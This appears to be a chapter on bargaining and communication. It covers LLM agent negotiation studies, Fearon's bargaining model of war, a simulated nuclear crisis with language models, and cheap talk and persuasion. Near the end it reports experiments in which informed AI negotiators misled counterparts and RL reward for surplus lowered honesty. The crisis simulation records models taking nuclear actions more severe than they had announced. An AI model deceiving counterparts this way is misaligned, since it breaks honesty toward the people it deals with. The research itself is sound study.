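With AI agents, researchers can set both sides' values and compare the outcome with an equilibrium. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, did this in 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A seller with a cost of 30 per unit and a buyer who could resell at 60 bargained for up to ten rounds over a quantity and a total payment. Only the buyer knew whether average demand would be 80 units or 40. Both agents' prompts included how much each side lost by waiting.

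A deal was worthwhile whether demand was high or low, so the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem did not apply. In the benchmark equilibrium, every pair agrees within two rounds. If the seller opens, a high-demand buyer accepts immediately, while a low-demand buyer makes a counter-offer in the next round. This is the same kind of screening as in the example with 79 and 70.

In the main set of 2,160 negotiations, the agents agreed 98.9% of the time and realised 95.4% of the first-best surplus, before counting the cost of delay. But they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 in equilibrium. Delay alone cost them 21% to 34% of the first-best surplus, depending on how impatient they were. After all losses, they kept 66.2%, compared with 96.4% in equilibrium. Stronger models found better contracts but took longer to do it:

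| Model tier | Rounds | Surplus before delay costs | Surplus after delay costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Mid-tier | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Baseline | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |

The discount factors were harsh for exchanges that take seconds, with some parties losing 60% of their gain in each round. Liang and Xu therefore treat the figures that account for delay as a stress test, not an estimate of what firms would lose.

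Poor screening helps explain the delay. Sellers that moved first proposed 60.5 units on average, halfway between average demand in the two cases, instead of making an offer that would separate the two types of buyer. The buyers showed some grasp of the situation. According to a coding of their reasoning, high-demand buyers tried to pass as low-demand ones in 13.8% of turns, while low-demand buyers did the reverse in 1.3%. But high-demand buyers pretended least when they were most impatient, which is when they would pretend most in equilibrium.

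Patience shifted the split in the direction theory predicts, but by less than predicted. Buyers that were much less patient than the seller got 40.2% of the surplus instead of the predicted 13%, and buyers that were much more patient got 70.9% instead of 91%. Liang and Xu attribute 90% of the explained variation in the split to patience, but all the factors in their analysis together explained only about 15% of the total variation.

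A principal who delegates can also choose how patient to make the agent, because the discount factor in the prompt need not match the principal's true one. When the true factor was 0.9, seller agents on all nine models did best on average if the prompt gave that figure. Buyer agents on five of the nine did better if the prompt understated their patience, even though impatience weakens a bargainer in Rubinstein's model. Speed may explain this, since pairs took 3.39 rounds when the prompts gave both sides 0.9 but 3.09 when the buyer's figure was 0.7. When the true factor was 0.7, sellers on seven models did better with a prompt that exaggerated their patience.

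A firm could not count on the same benefit in practice. The researchers gave both agents the chosen figure as a fact, but a real counterparty would have little reason to believe it. They also picked the best setting after seeing the results, which tends to overstate the gain.

### Knowing the other side

The buyers in the supply-chain experiment always knew the demand, so it cannot show what that knowledge was worth to them. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, varied who knew what. Two agents built on the model Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, warranty and delivery date. In some conditions, an agent received a ranked list of what mattered to the other side. The researchers scored each deal from 0, where a party would walk away, to 1, its ideal outcome. They ran 100 trials in each condition:

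| Who knew the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

Telling the seller what the buyer wanted raised the buyer's score and lowered the seller's, although the seller's drop is small enough that chance might explain it. The scores appear to cover only completed deals. If failed negotiations count as 0, the informed seller's average falls from about 0.39 to 0.31 and the buyer's hardly changes. With a second model, DeepSeek-R1, informing the seller again raised the buyer's score by 0.07, but the seller lost less and impasses did not become more common.

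In their reasoning, the agents often identified the other side's priorities correctly and early on. But sellers tended to concede what buyers wanted without getting anything in return. When the two sides wanted different models or interiors, the price was about the same whichever side gave way. The first price that either agent proposed was a much better predictor of the final price than how much either side cared about price.

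The researchers advised informed agents in their prompts to demand something for each concession and to leave the other side just enough to accept. When the researchers also made both agents write down a specific trade before each offer, impasses between informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals were no more efficient. But the researchers also stressed in the prompts that reaching a deal was important, which may have made the sellers more accommodating.

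In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) told agents the worst price the other side would accept, which a list of priorities does not reveal. Buyers and sellers bargained over groceries, submitting prices simultaneously for up to six rounds. With all five models tested, the better-informed side got the smaller share of the surplus. Sellers that knew the buyer's limit got 28% to 42%, and buyers that knew the seller's limit got 32% to 37%. The researchers attribute this to uninformed agents setting ambitious anchors and informed agents conceding towards them. At least 97.5% of negotiations ended in a deal in every condition. Here too the theorem was no obstacle, because the buyer's range of values always lay above the seller's.

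Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, reached a different conclusion. A supplier and a purchaser had up to ten rounds to agree on a price, with the supplier always going first. In one version, the supplier's cost was 40 and the purchaser's limit was 120. In the other, the figures were 70 and 150. The supplier knew either only its own cost, or also one of the following:

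- a vague hint that the purchaser was in a hurry;
- confirmation of the hurry and of the lack of other suppliers;
- those two facts and the purchaser's exact limit.

The supplier's share of the surplus was highest when it knew the limit, reaching 56% in the first version (a price of about 85) and 68% in the second (about 124). Knowing less had no consistent effect, since the vague hint slightly lowered the supplier's share in the first version and raised it in the second. Huang and colleagues also report that agreement almost disappeared in the second version when the supplier knew about the hurry and the lack of alternatives. But they ran each setting only three times and did not publish counts of failed deals by information level, so the results are weak evidence that partial knowledge prevents agreement.

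### Why the answers differ

The findings differ partly because the studies addressed different questions. Liang and Xu measured how much surplus agents realised despite an information gap, and we can learn little from their high agreement rate about whether information helps the party that has it. The car-sale and supplier experiments did measure whether it helps, but they gave agents different kinds of information. A supplier that knows the purchaser's limit can use it directly to set a price, while a car seller that knows the buyer cares about the warranty still has to work out what to ask for in exchange and get the buyer to agree.

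That cannot be the whole explanation, because the grocery agents knew the other side's limit and still did badly. The order of moves may also matter. The supplier always made the first offer and could anchor the negotiation near the purchaser's limit, but the grocery agents submitted their prices at the same time.

Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *Who Should Know What?*, which tests ten models on the same markets with different amounts of information. In one experiment, a buyer and a seller could exchange only an offer and a reply. When GPT-5.1 agents knew only that a worthwhile price existed, sellers that opened got 68.8% of the surplus on average in completed deals. When both sides knew the exact values, sellers got 97.3% if they opened and 0.4% if they responded. With six messages instead of two, those shares were 74.5% and 32.6%. Information most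 helped the agent that could make the only offer, as in the ultimatum game.

Whether more detailed information about the other side's preferences helps also depends on the model and on how hard it is to find a good deal. When agents traded two kinds of goods, giving them the other side's exact values instead of a ranking raised Claude Sonnet 5's share of the possible gains from 72.1% to 85.6%, but lowered GPT-6 Sol's from 97.7% to 90.8%. GPT-6 Sol could already find good trades from the ranking, and with exact values its agents made more counter-offers that increased their own gain at the expense of the total. With ten kinds of goods, there were many more possible trades, and exact values helped nine of the ten models.

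Full information can even block trades. Erdogan and colleagues also had three buyers and three sellers submit sealed prices in a larger version of Chatterjee and Samuelson's game. Agents built on Claude Opus 5.5 realised 94.6% of the possible surplus when they knew how the buyers' values and the sellers' costs ranked, but only 64.1% when they knew every figure exactly, because sellers then asked for more and buyers offered less. They could all have named one price at which every worthwhile trade went through, but there was usually a range of such prices, and each side held out for the end that favoured it.

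## Why do disputes turn into costly fights?

When a sale falls through, both sides keep what they had. But countries that cannot agree on a border may go to war, firms may go to court, and unions may strike. A fight eventually settles the dispute, but it uses up part of what the two sides wanted. If they had agreed on the same outcome at the start, both would have avoided that loss. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) says the central puzzle about war is why states fight despite such losses. The *bargaining model of war*, which political scientists have built around this puzzle, treats war as a failed negotiation.

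### The bargaining range

Suppose countries A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise B does. The war costs them cA and cB, in the same units as the territory. On average, A can expect p − cA from a war and B can expect 1 − p − cB. These are their reservation values. If a settlement gives A a share x, A prefers it to war when

x > p − cA

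and B, which gets 1 − x, prefers it when

x < p + cB

Because war has costs for both sides, p − cA is always lower than p + cB, so some settlements are better than war for both. If p is 0.6 and each side's costs are 0.1, both sides prefer any share for A between 0.5 and 0.7 to war. The width of this *bargaining range*, 0.2, is the surplus from avoiding war and equals the two sides' combined costs.

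Making A stronger shifts the range but does not eliminate it. If A would win with probability 0.9, the range runs from 0.8 to 1. Unequal power can therefore explain why a country gets a bad deal, but not why it fights. Fearon argues that two other common explanations fail for the same reason: that no world government exists to prevent wars, and that leaders sometimes expect to gain from them. A government that expects 0.5 from a war would still prefer a peaceful deal worth 0.55.

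The result assumes that neither side likes to gamble, that they can divide the territory at any point, and that both recognise there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. If both sides actively dislike risk, the range is wider, because a settlement spares them the gamble as well as the cost of fighting.

### Guessing what the other side would accept

Now suppose that B makes a single offer without knowing whether a war would cost A 0.1 or 0.4. A accepts any offer at least as good as war, so it needs 0.5 if its costs are low but only 0.2 if they are high. Offering 0.5 is safe and leaves B with 0.5. Offering 0.2 leaves B with 0.8 if A's costs are high but starts a war if they are low, and B expects only 0.3 from that war. If q is the probability that A's costs are high, the low offer is better for B on average when

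0.8q + 0.3(1 − q) > 0.5

This holds whenever q is above 0.4. If q is 0.5, the gamble is worth 0.55 to B, and war breaks out half the time. The seller who asked for 79 before dropping to 70 was screening the buyer in the same way, but the buyer's refusal only delayed the sale.

Someone who knew everything that B knew could work out the risk of war in this example, but not whether war would follow. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, therefore argues that explaining why one particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin landed heads. He considers the conditions that Fearon identifies necessary for war but not sufficient.

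B would learn nothing by asking A about its costs, because a high-cost A would claim low ones to raise the offer from 0.2 to 0.5. Fearon finds this problem in the July 1914 crisis. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian military measures against Serbia. Germany's leaders discounted such warnings because they had expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg" whatever Russia intended. A government can be more convincing if it takes a step that a government unwilling to fight would avoid, such as mobilising its army, but this can itself bring war closer.

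The two sides may also disagree about p. In another of Fearon's examples, two states can divide $100 or pay $20 each to fight over it. If both think they have an even chance of winning, each expects $30 from a war, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. If both are certain of winning, neither will accept less than $80. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate, so their disagreement must come from private information. Before the war of 1904, Russia's leaders thought they would almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese claims about that army, and Japan could have ruined its war plan by explaining it to them.

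The claim that people with the same information should make the same estimate is open to doubt. Sports commentators who have watched the same matches predict different results, and wars are probably harder to predict than matches. Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts reach different conclusions because the world is complex, but he excludes this from his theory because he counts it as a limit on rationality.

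### When power is about to shift

Countries may fight even when they have no secrets from each other. Suppose A and B have a prize of 1 to divide this year and another next year, and a war now would settle who gets both. B would win that war with probability 0.7. But A is growing stronger and would win a war next year with probability 0.9. A war still reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

If B attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If B waits, A can offer it all of this year's prize, worth 1. But next year A could expect 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from fighting and will not accept less, so B will get at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to B, so B attacks.

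A would like to prevent this war, from which it expects only 0.5. It could promise B 0.7 of the prize in both years. B would then have 1.4 and A would have 0.6, so both would do better than by fighting. But next year A will be strong enough to insist on 0.8 and will have no reason to settle for 0.3. B knows this, so it does not believe the promise. Fearon calls this a *commitment problem*: a deal that both sides prefer to fighting fails because at least one of them would have a reason to break it.

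B in this example attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once A was stronger, not because it fears an attack by A. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait in this way. Iraq was not going to invade the United States, but control over more of the world's oil would have given it more bargaining power.

The shift in power has to be large and fast. If A would win next year with probability 0.6 instead of 0.9, B could get up to 1.5 by waiting, and A could concede enough to keep the peace. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that large, rapid shifts underlie several apparently different causes of war. One is a dispute over something that makes its owner stronger, such as the Golan Heights, because a side that gives it up may then face larger demands.

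A surprise attack can shift power even faster. Suppose A would win with probability 0.75 if it struck first, but only 0.45 if B did. If war costs each side 0.1, A will hold back only if it gets at least 0.65 of the territory, and B only if A gets no more than 0.55, so no division satisfies both. Fearon doubts that an advantage from striking first often causes war by itself, since the European powers had been at peace before 1914 with the same military technology. He thinks it more plausible that the advantage narrows the bargaining range, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

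### Prizes that cannot be divided

Some prizes, such as a throne, seem impossible to share. If the throne is worth 1 and the odds and costs are the same as in the first example, A expects 0.5 from a war and B expects 0.3. Whichever side doesn't get the throne is left with nothing, so it would rather fight.

Fearon accepts that a dispute over something indivisible could cause a rational war but doubts that this happens often. Governments can usually pay each other, make concessions on other issues, take turns or draw lots. According to one history he cites, Mafia families avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. When governments can't do such things, he suspects that domestic politics is usually the obstacle. For example, eighteenth-century princes could sell and partition land more easily than governments could after the rise of nationalism.

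Powell goes further and argues that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible. Suppose A and B hold a lottery that gives A the throne with probability 0.6. The lottery is worth 0.6 to A and 0.4 to B, which is 0.1 more for each than they expect from a war. But if A loses the draw, it has nothing and can still expect 0.5 by fighting. Both countries prefer the lottery to war beforehand, but they cannot bind the loser to accept the result. Powell therefore treats indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem, not a separate explanation for war.

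### Long wars, biased leaders and private gains

Private information better explains how wars start than why they last. Powell cites figures showing that, of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten. By then, both sides should know a good deal about each other's strength and determination. Commitment problems may explain why they keep fighting, but Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that existing theories did not show how fighting resolves these problems. A theory that does not show this cannot easily explain why the wars end.

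Standard models based on private information also imply that a government that knew its opponent's lowest acceptable terms would always grant them, however harsh, because fighting would be worse. Powell thinks this fits Britain in 1939 badly, because British leaders became more willing to fight as they became more certain of what Hitler wanted. Powell also suggests that peace can be too expensive. If each country in the first example had to spend 0.02 a year on weapons to deter the other, five years of deterrence would cost it as much as a war. A government might then prefer to try to remove the threat for good.

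Other objections concern the assumption that countries behave like rational individuals. The historian Geoffrey Blainey attributed optimism before wars partly to moods with no basis in fact. Fearon does not deny that leaders have such biases, but he replies that researchers need to know what rational leaders would do before they can test whether a war requires a psychological explanation.

Leaders may also start wars because other people bear the costs. The model can represent this by replacing A's costs with those of its leader. If the leader bears no costs, the range shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.6–0.7. It disappears only if the leader gains more from the fighting itself than the war costs B, perhaps by staying in office. Even then, the people who would suffer could in principle pay the leader to keep the peace, so a complete explanation also has to show why they can't. Fearon considers conflicts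 of interest between leaders and citizens very important in practice, although he leaves them out of his theory.

### Commitment problems in the laboratory

The prospect of further rounds can encourage cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, but when power is shifting, it can have the opposite effect. In Fearon's full model, the two sides divide a prize in every period without end, and the rising side, A, makes the demands. A's chance of winning a war is p₁ in the first period and p₂ afterwards, and both sides have the discount factor δ. B attacks immediately if

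δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)²

With p₁ = 0.3, p₂ = 0.9 and cB = 0.1, as in the two-year example, A can buy B off if δ is 0.3, but B attacks if δ is above about 0.38. A victory settles every future division, so it is worth more to a side that cares more about the future (a higher δ).

Two laboratory experiments support this prediction. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (Tingley, 2011), people repeatedly divided a resource while their bargaining strength changed, and the outcomes were less efficient when further rounds were more likely. In *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future* (McBride and Skaperdas, 2014), people chose between settling and fighting, and a fight changed their later positions. They fought more often as the future became more important.

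The experiments show that the mechanism can affect real people, not only the perfectly rational players in the model. They provide less evidence about how often it causes wars, because the rules of the experiment set how power will shift, while governments have to guess how quickly a rival is growing and whether a war would settle the matter.

### Language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers can't experiment with real wars, but they can have language models play the leaders in simulated ones. In an early study of this kind, Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate simplified conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used longer games in which models could build reputations and learn from earlier turns. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, six between each pair of models and one between each model and a copy of itself.

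The models led two fictional nuclear powers based loosely on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played through seven crisis scenarios, such as a threatened alliance, a fight over resources or fear of a first strike. On each turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved simultaneously. They could choose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

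The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Nuclear-level actions also had a 5–15% chance of accidentally becoming one to three steps more severe, and only the side that took the action knew that this was an accident.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models, no deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
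| Wins against other models, with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 64% | 79% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 14% | 7% |

The percentages in the table are shares of games. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after 18% of those that involved tactical use or worse. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession or surrender. The mildest action any model took was to return to the starting position, which made up 6.9% of the models' choices.

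GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times by accident after choosing a less severe nuclear action. Gemini was the only model to choose all-out war deliberately. GPT-5.2 usually showed restraint and lost when there was no deadline, but it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game that had one. In one game, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's failure to follow through on an earlier nuclear threat as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then issued a strategic nuclear threat and won. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's training made it reluctant to escalate but did not rule escalation out, though he notes that he cannot test this without details of the training.

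The announcements gave opponents little protection against such surprises. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its actions around the threshold for using nuclear weapons were more severe than announced. Payne also concludes that mutual credibility can speed up a conflict, because two copies of Claude that rated each other highly credible finished their game in seven turns. But two copies of GPT-5.2 also rated each other highly credible and played the full 40 turns. Each model played a copy of itself only once, so the effect of credibility is hard to separate from the model's general behaviour.

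### From simulated leaders to real ones

The scoring makes it difficult to apply these results to real wars. In the bargaining model, a settlement saves value that fighting would destroy, whereas in Payne's game one side's territorial gain was the other's loss. Fighting wore down both sides' forces but not the territory at stake, so a settlement created no surplus in the score. A model that never made concessions may have been responding to rules that rewarded escalation. A side that was losing on the last turn also had little reason to hold back, because losing narrowly still counted as losing. The game therefore cannot test why parties fight when both would gain from settling.

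The scenarios may also have influenced the models' reasoning. In every game about a rising and a declining power, Payne found arguments for acting before the balance of power shifted, and he counts this as support for theories of preventive war. But the instructions told the attacking side that "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude cited that line when it explained its decisions. The deadlines came with different scenarios, and Payne acknowledges that he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the rest of the story. GPT-5.2's record against other models without a deadline is based on only four games.

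The study had no human players, so it cannot show whether people would have escalated less under the same rules. Payne describes an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a crisis scenario between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the researchers described the scenario. This is a reason to be cautious about using models as substitutes for human leaders.

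The simulation is better evidence about the models, which matters if governments use them to analyse crises. Anyone who tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have thought it cautious. To learn more about why settlements fail, researchers could subtract the costs of fighting from both sides' scores and let the models agree on a division of the territory. They could then keep the bargaining range fixed and vary whether each side knows the other's costs, or whether one side is about to become stronger.

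## How can a better-informed party mislead the other?

A buyer learns little from a seller's praise, just as Germany's leaders learned little from Russia's warnings in July 1914, because a seller has as much reason to praise a faulty machine as a working one. Private information can prevent two parties from reaching a deal even if they never talk, but talking gives the better-informed party another way to benefit from what it knows. How much it can benefit depends on whether it can lie, stay silent or choose what the other party finds out.

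### Talk that nobody can check

Economists call a message *cheap talk* when the sender gives up nothing to send it, nobody can verify it, and it binds nobody. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much an expert can convey through cheap talk to a decision-maker with somewhat different interests.

Suppose a firm asks a contractor how much to spend on maintaining a machine. Only the contractor knows the right budget, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The firm's loss is the square of the gap between what it spends and the right budget. The contractor wants the firm to spend 5 more than the right budget, and its loss is the square of the gap between what the firm spends and this higher figure.

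The contractor cannot credibly name the exact budget. If the firm believed every figure, the contractor would add 5. The firm would expect this and subtract 5, so the contractor would add 10, and so on. But a rough category can be credible. In the most informative equilibrium, the contractor reports only whether the right budget is low, medium or high, and the firm spends the midpoint of that range:

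| Report | Right budget | Firm spends |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 to 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Medium | 13.3 to 46.7 | 30 |
| High | 46.7 to 100 | 73.3 |

If the right budget is 10, the contractor would like the firm to spend 15. An honest report of "low" leads the firm to spend 6.7, which is 8.3 too little for the contractor. The smallest exaggeration available, "medium", leads it to spend 30, which is 15 too much, so the contractor tells the truth.

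At each boundary between two ranges, the contractor must be equally happy with either report. On a scale from 0 to 1, with boundaries t₀, t₁, t₂ and so on and a bias of b, Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of an MIT course on game theory, shows that this requires

tₙ₊₁ = 2tₙ − tₙ₋₁ + 4b

Each range is therefore 4b longer than the one before it. Here b is 1/20, so the difference is 0.2, and three ranges with lengths of 2/15, 1/3 and 8/15 fill the scale. A fourth cannot fit, because even if the first range had no length, the other three would add up to 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.6 = 1.2, and the scale's length is only 1. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two ranges cannot fit, and the contractor can convey nothing.

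In this equilibrium the firm spends exactly the right amount on average, so the contractor does not fool it and gets none of the extra 5. The harm comes from lost information, which leaves the firm with a typical error of about 13. That is smaller than the typical error of 29 it would make by spending 50 every time, but both sides would be better off if the contractor could commit to reporting the exact figure.

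There is always another equilibrium, in which the firm ignores whatever the contractor says. If a seller has one good and wants to sell it whatever its quality, the only equilibrium is one in which the buyer ignores the seller's claims. But comparisons can be more credible than praise. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods, and a buyer who wants at most one of them cannot tell which is better. The seller doesn't care which one sells, so it has no reason to lie. Naming the better one raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3 and makes the buyer better off too. If one good had a higher profit margin, the seller would have a reason to lie.

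### Why silence is bad news

Other messages come with proof. For example, a seller may be able to hide an inspection report but not alter it. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this case in 1981. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2009) describes it as one in which agents can withhold information but not lie.

Suppose a machine is equally likely to be worth 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 to a buyer. The seller has a report that proves the value and can show it for free. The buyer pays what the machine is worth on average, given what the buyer knows. If every seller stayed silent, the price would be 60, so sellers with machines worth 80 or 100 would earn more by showing their reports. The silent sellers' machines would then be worth 40 on average, which gives a seller with a machine worth 60 a reason to show the report too. The average falls to 30, so a seller with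 a machine worth 40 also shows the report. Only a seller with the worst machine stays silent, so the buyer can infer from silence that the machine is worth 20. Economists call this process *unravelling*.

It depends on the buyer knowing that the seller has a report. Suppose half of all sellers never had their machines inspected and cannot prove it. Their machines are worth 60 on average, and sellers of machines worth 20 or 40 can hide among them. The average value of a machine without a report is then

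(0.5 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 + 0.1 × 40) / 0.7 = 51.4

Sellers with reports of 60 or more still show them. The seller of a machine worth 20 gets 51.4 for it without saying anything false. The buyer again pays the right price on average, but overpays for the bad machines and underpays for the good ones that nobody inspected.

### Choosing the test

An interested party that decides what the other side will learn can gain even if it cannot lie or hide anything. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) illustrates this with a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible and a judge who wants correct verdicts. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the full result, and the judge knows how the investigation works.

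Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is probably innocent. With a perfect investigation, the judge convicts the 30% of defendants who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from a test that flags every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it flags 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. A flagged defendant is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, which is just enough for the judge to convict in this model, so the conviction rate is 60%.

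The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. Rational updating requires only that the judge's beliefs average out to the original 30%, and they do (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3). But the information doesn't help the judge reach more correct verdicts. Acquitting everyone would give the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100. With the test, the judge is right about all 40 defendants who are cleared and 30 of the 60 who are convicted, which is also 70.

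This counts as persuasion because the judge knows how lenient the test is. The same test would deceive a judge who thought it was strict. The prosecutor must also be unable to suppress results. Suppose the prosecutor could secretly repeat the test once after a negative result, and the two results were independent. About 67% of innocent defendants would then be flagged at least once, so only 39% of flagged defendants would be guilty. A judge who knew about the repeats would acquit everyone. Wolitzky notes that it is often inappropriate to assume that a sender can commit itself in this way. For example, a seller might pay for three inspections and show the buyer only one.

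### Lying and trust in the laboratory

In all these models, a receiver who reasons correctly is never wrong on average. In practice, receivers can be wrong on average, and senders are often more honest than selfish senders would be.

In an experiment in Gneezy's *Deception* (2005), a sender knew how much two options would pay each player and advised the receiver on which would pay the receiver more. The receiver, who did not know the amounts, then chose between them. A selfish sender who expected the receiver to follow the advice would lie whenever lying earned the sender more money. Gneezy's senders lied more often when they had more to gain, but less often when the lie would cost the receiver more.

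Many people also stop short of the most profitable lie. Fischbacher and Heusi (2008) let volunteers roll a die in private and paid them according to the number they reported. Nobody could catch an individual liar, but the researchers compared all the reports with what honest rolls would produce and estimated that 39% of inexperienced participants were completely honest and about 20% lied as much as possible. Many others lied but did not claim the highest payoff.

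Receivers tend to trust senders too much. When Cai and Wang tested Crawford and Sobel's model in the laboratory in 2006, receivers relied on messages more than they would in equilibrium. Senders also revealed more than the most informative equilibrium allows, so some of that trust was justified. But it also gives a dishonest sender an opportunity to mislead receivers that the model rules out. A firm that takes the contractor's figure at face value will spend 5 too much every time.

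People also infer too little from silence. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), senders could reveal a number truthfully or withhold it, and they earned more if the receiver guessed high. Senders often withheld low numbers, and receivers guessed too high when they were told nothing. A seller facing such buyers can profit from hiding a bad report even if every buyer knows that the report exists.

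### AI agents that mislead without profit

In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' grocery negotiations, agents that knew the other side's reservation value got the smaller share of the surplus. The researchers also examined whether the agents told the truth. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B, each bargaining with a copy of itself. There were four conditions: both agents knew both reservation values, only the seller did, only the buyer did, or each knew only its own. An agent that did not know the other side's value knew the range it came from. Each model played 80 negotiations per condition, and the agents sent a written message with every price.

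GPT-5.2 then read the messages, with both reservation values in front of it, and scored the agents from 0 to 4. On the honesty scale, 0 meant an outright lie about the agent's own limit, 1 a misleading claim that was not technically a lie, and 2 keeping quiet about unfavourable facts without misleading anyone. Higher scores meant increasing openness. On the credulity scale, 2 meant that the agent assessed claims critically, and 3 that it tended to accept them without pushing back. When only one side knew both values, the average scores were:

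| | Honesty of informed seller | Honesty of informed buyer | Credulity of uninformed buyer | Credulity of uninformed seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.09 | 1.02 | 2.58 | 2.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.04 | 1.01 | 2.28 | 2.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.20 | 1.16 | 2.25 | 2.35 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.13 | 1.26 | 2.31 | 2.51 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.25 | 1.23 | 2.48 | 2.69 |

Informed agents usually misled the other side without telling an outright lie. When neither side knew the other's value, most agents were more sceptical, and with every model, sellers were less honest than buyers. In one of these negotiations, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller that would have accepted $1.32 for a loaf of bread told the buyer that it could not go below $2.30. They agreed on $2.30, which gave the seller about three quarters of the surplus.

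That lie may have paid off, but in general the informed agents seem to have gained little from their misleading claims. Miceli-Barone and colleagues suggest that these claims were not convincing enough to move the price, whereas an uninformed agent could open with an ambitious price without making a factual claim that anyone could question. Elsewhere they attribute the price gaps to concessions by credulous, uninformed agents, but their own figures show the opposite. The experiment cannot settle how much the misleading claims were worth, because no informed agents were told to be honest. Comparing the models' profits does not help either, because a model that bargains with itself and nearly always makes a deal must get an average share of about half over both roles, however much it lies.

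The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, by *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded the agent only for its own share of the surplus, not for honesty. With either of two training methods, a trained buyer that knew the seller's limit lowered the price by about 45% of the surplus, and its honesty score fell by about 0.35. A trained seller that knew the buyer's limit raised the price by 35% or 47% of the surplus, depending on the method, and its honesty score fell by 0.44 or 0.72. With the more aggressive method, the average price slightly exceeded the most the buyer should have paid, so untrained buyers lost money.

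Aggression hurt the seller too. Its deal rate fell by 13 percentage points with one method and 28 with the other, and the more aggressive seller gained less overall. Training a single model to play both roles also reduced the share of the surplus that the two sides realised together. With one method, when only the buyer knew both values, that share fell from 90.0% before training to 83.1%.

It is less clear that training made the models better at deceiving. The trained model's messages stayed bland while its prices became extreme. In one example, an untrained seller and a trained one both opened by offering a fair price, but the trained seller asked for $7.00 for salt worth at most $6.17 to the buyer. The judge, GPT-5.2, scored the untrained seller 2 for honesty and the trained one 0. It may have treated an excessive price as a kind of lie, in which case the fall in honesty partly measures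 harder bargaining. A buyer that pays more than its own limit has also failed to keep to that limit, which is a simpler task than detecting lies.

### AI against expert persuaders

An AI system can also influence people without deceiving them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 online conversations. In the main experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and then rated it again. They did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. The researchers measured each group's effect against conversations about a neutral topic:

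| Persuaders | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

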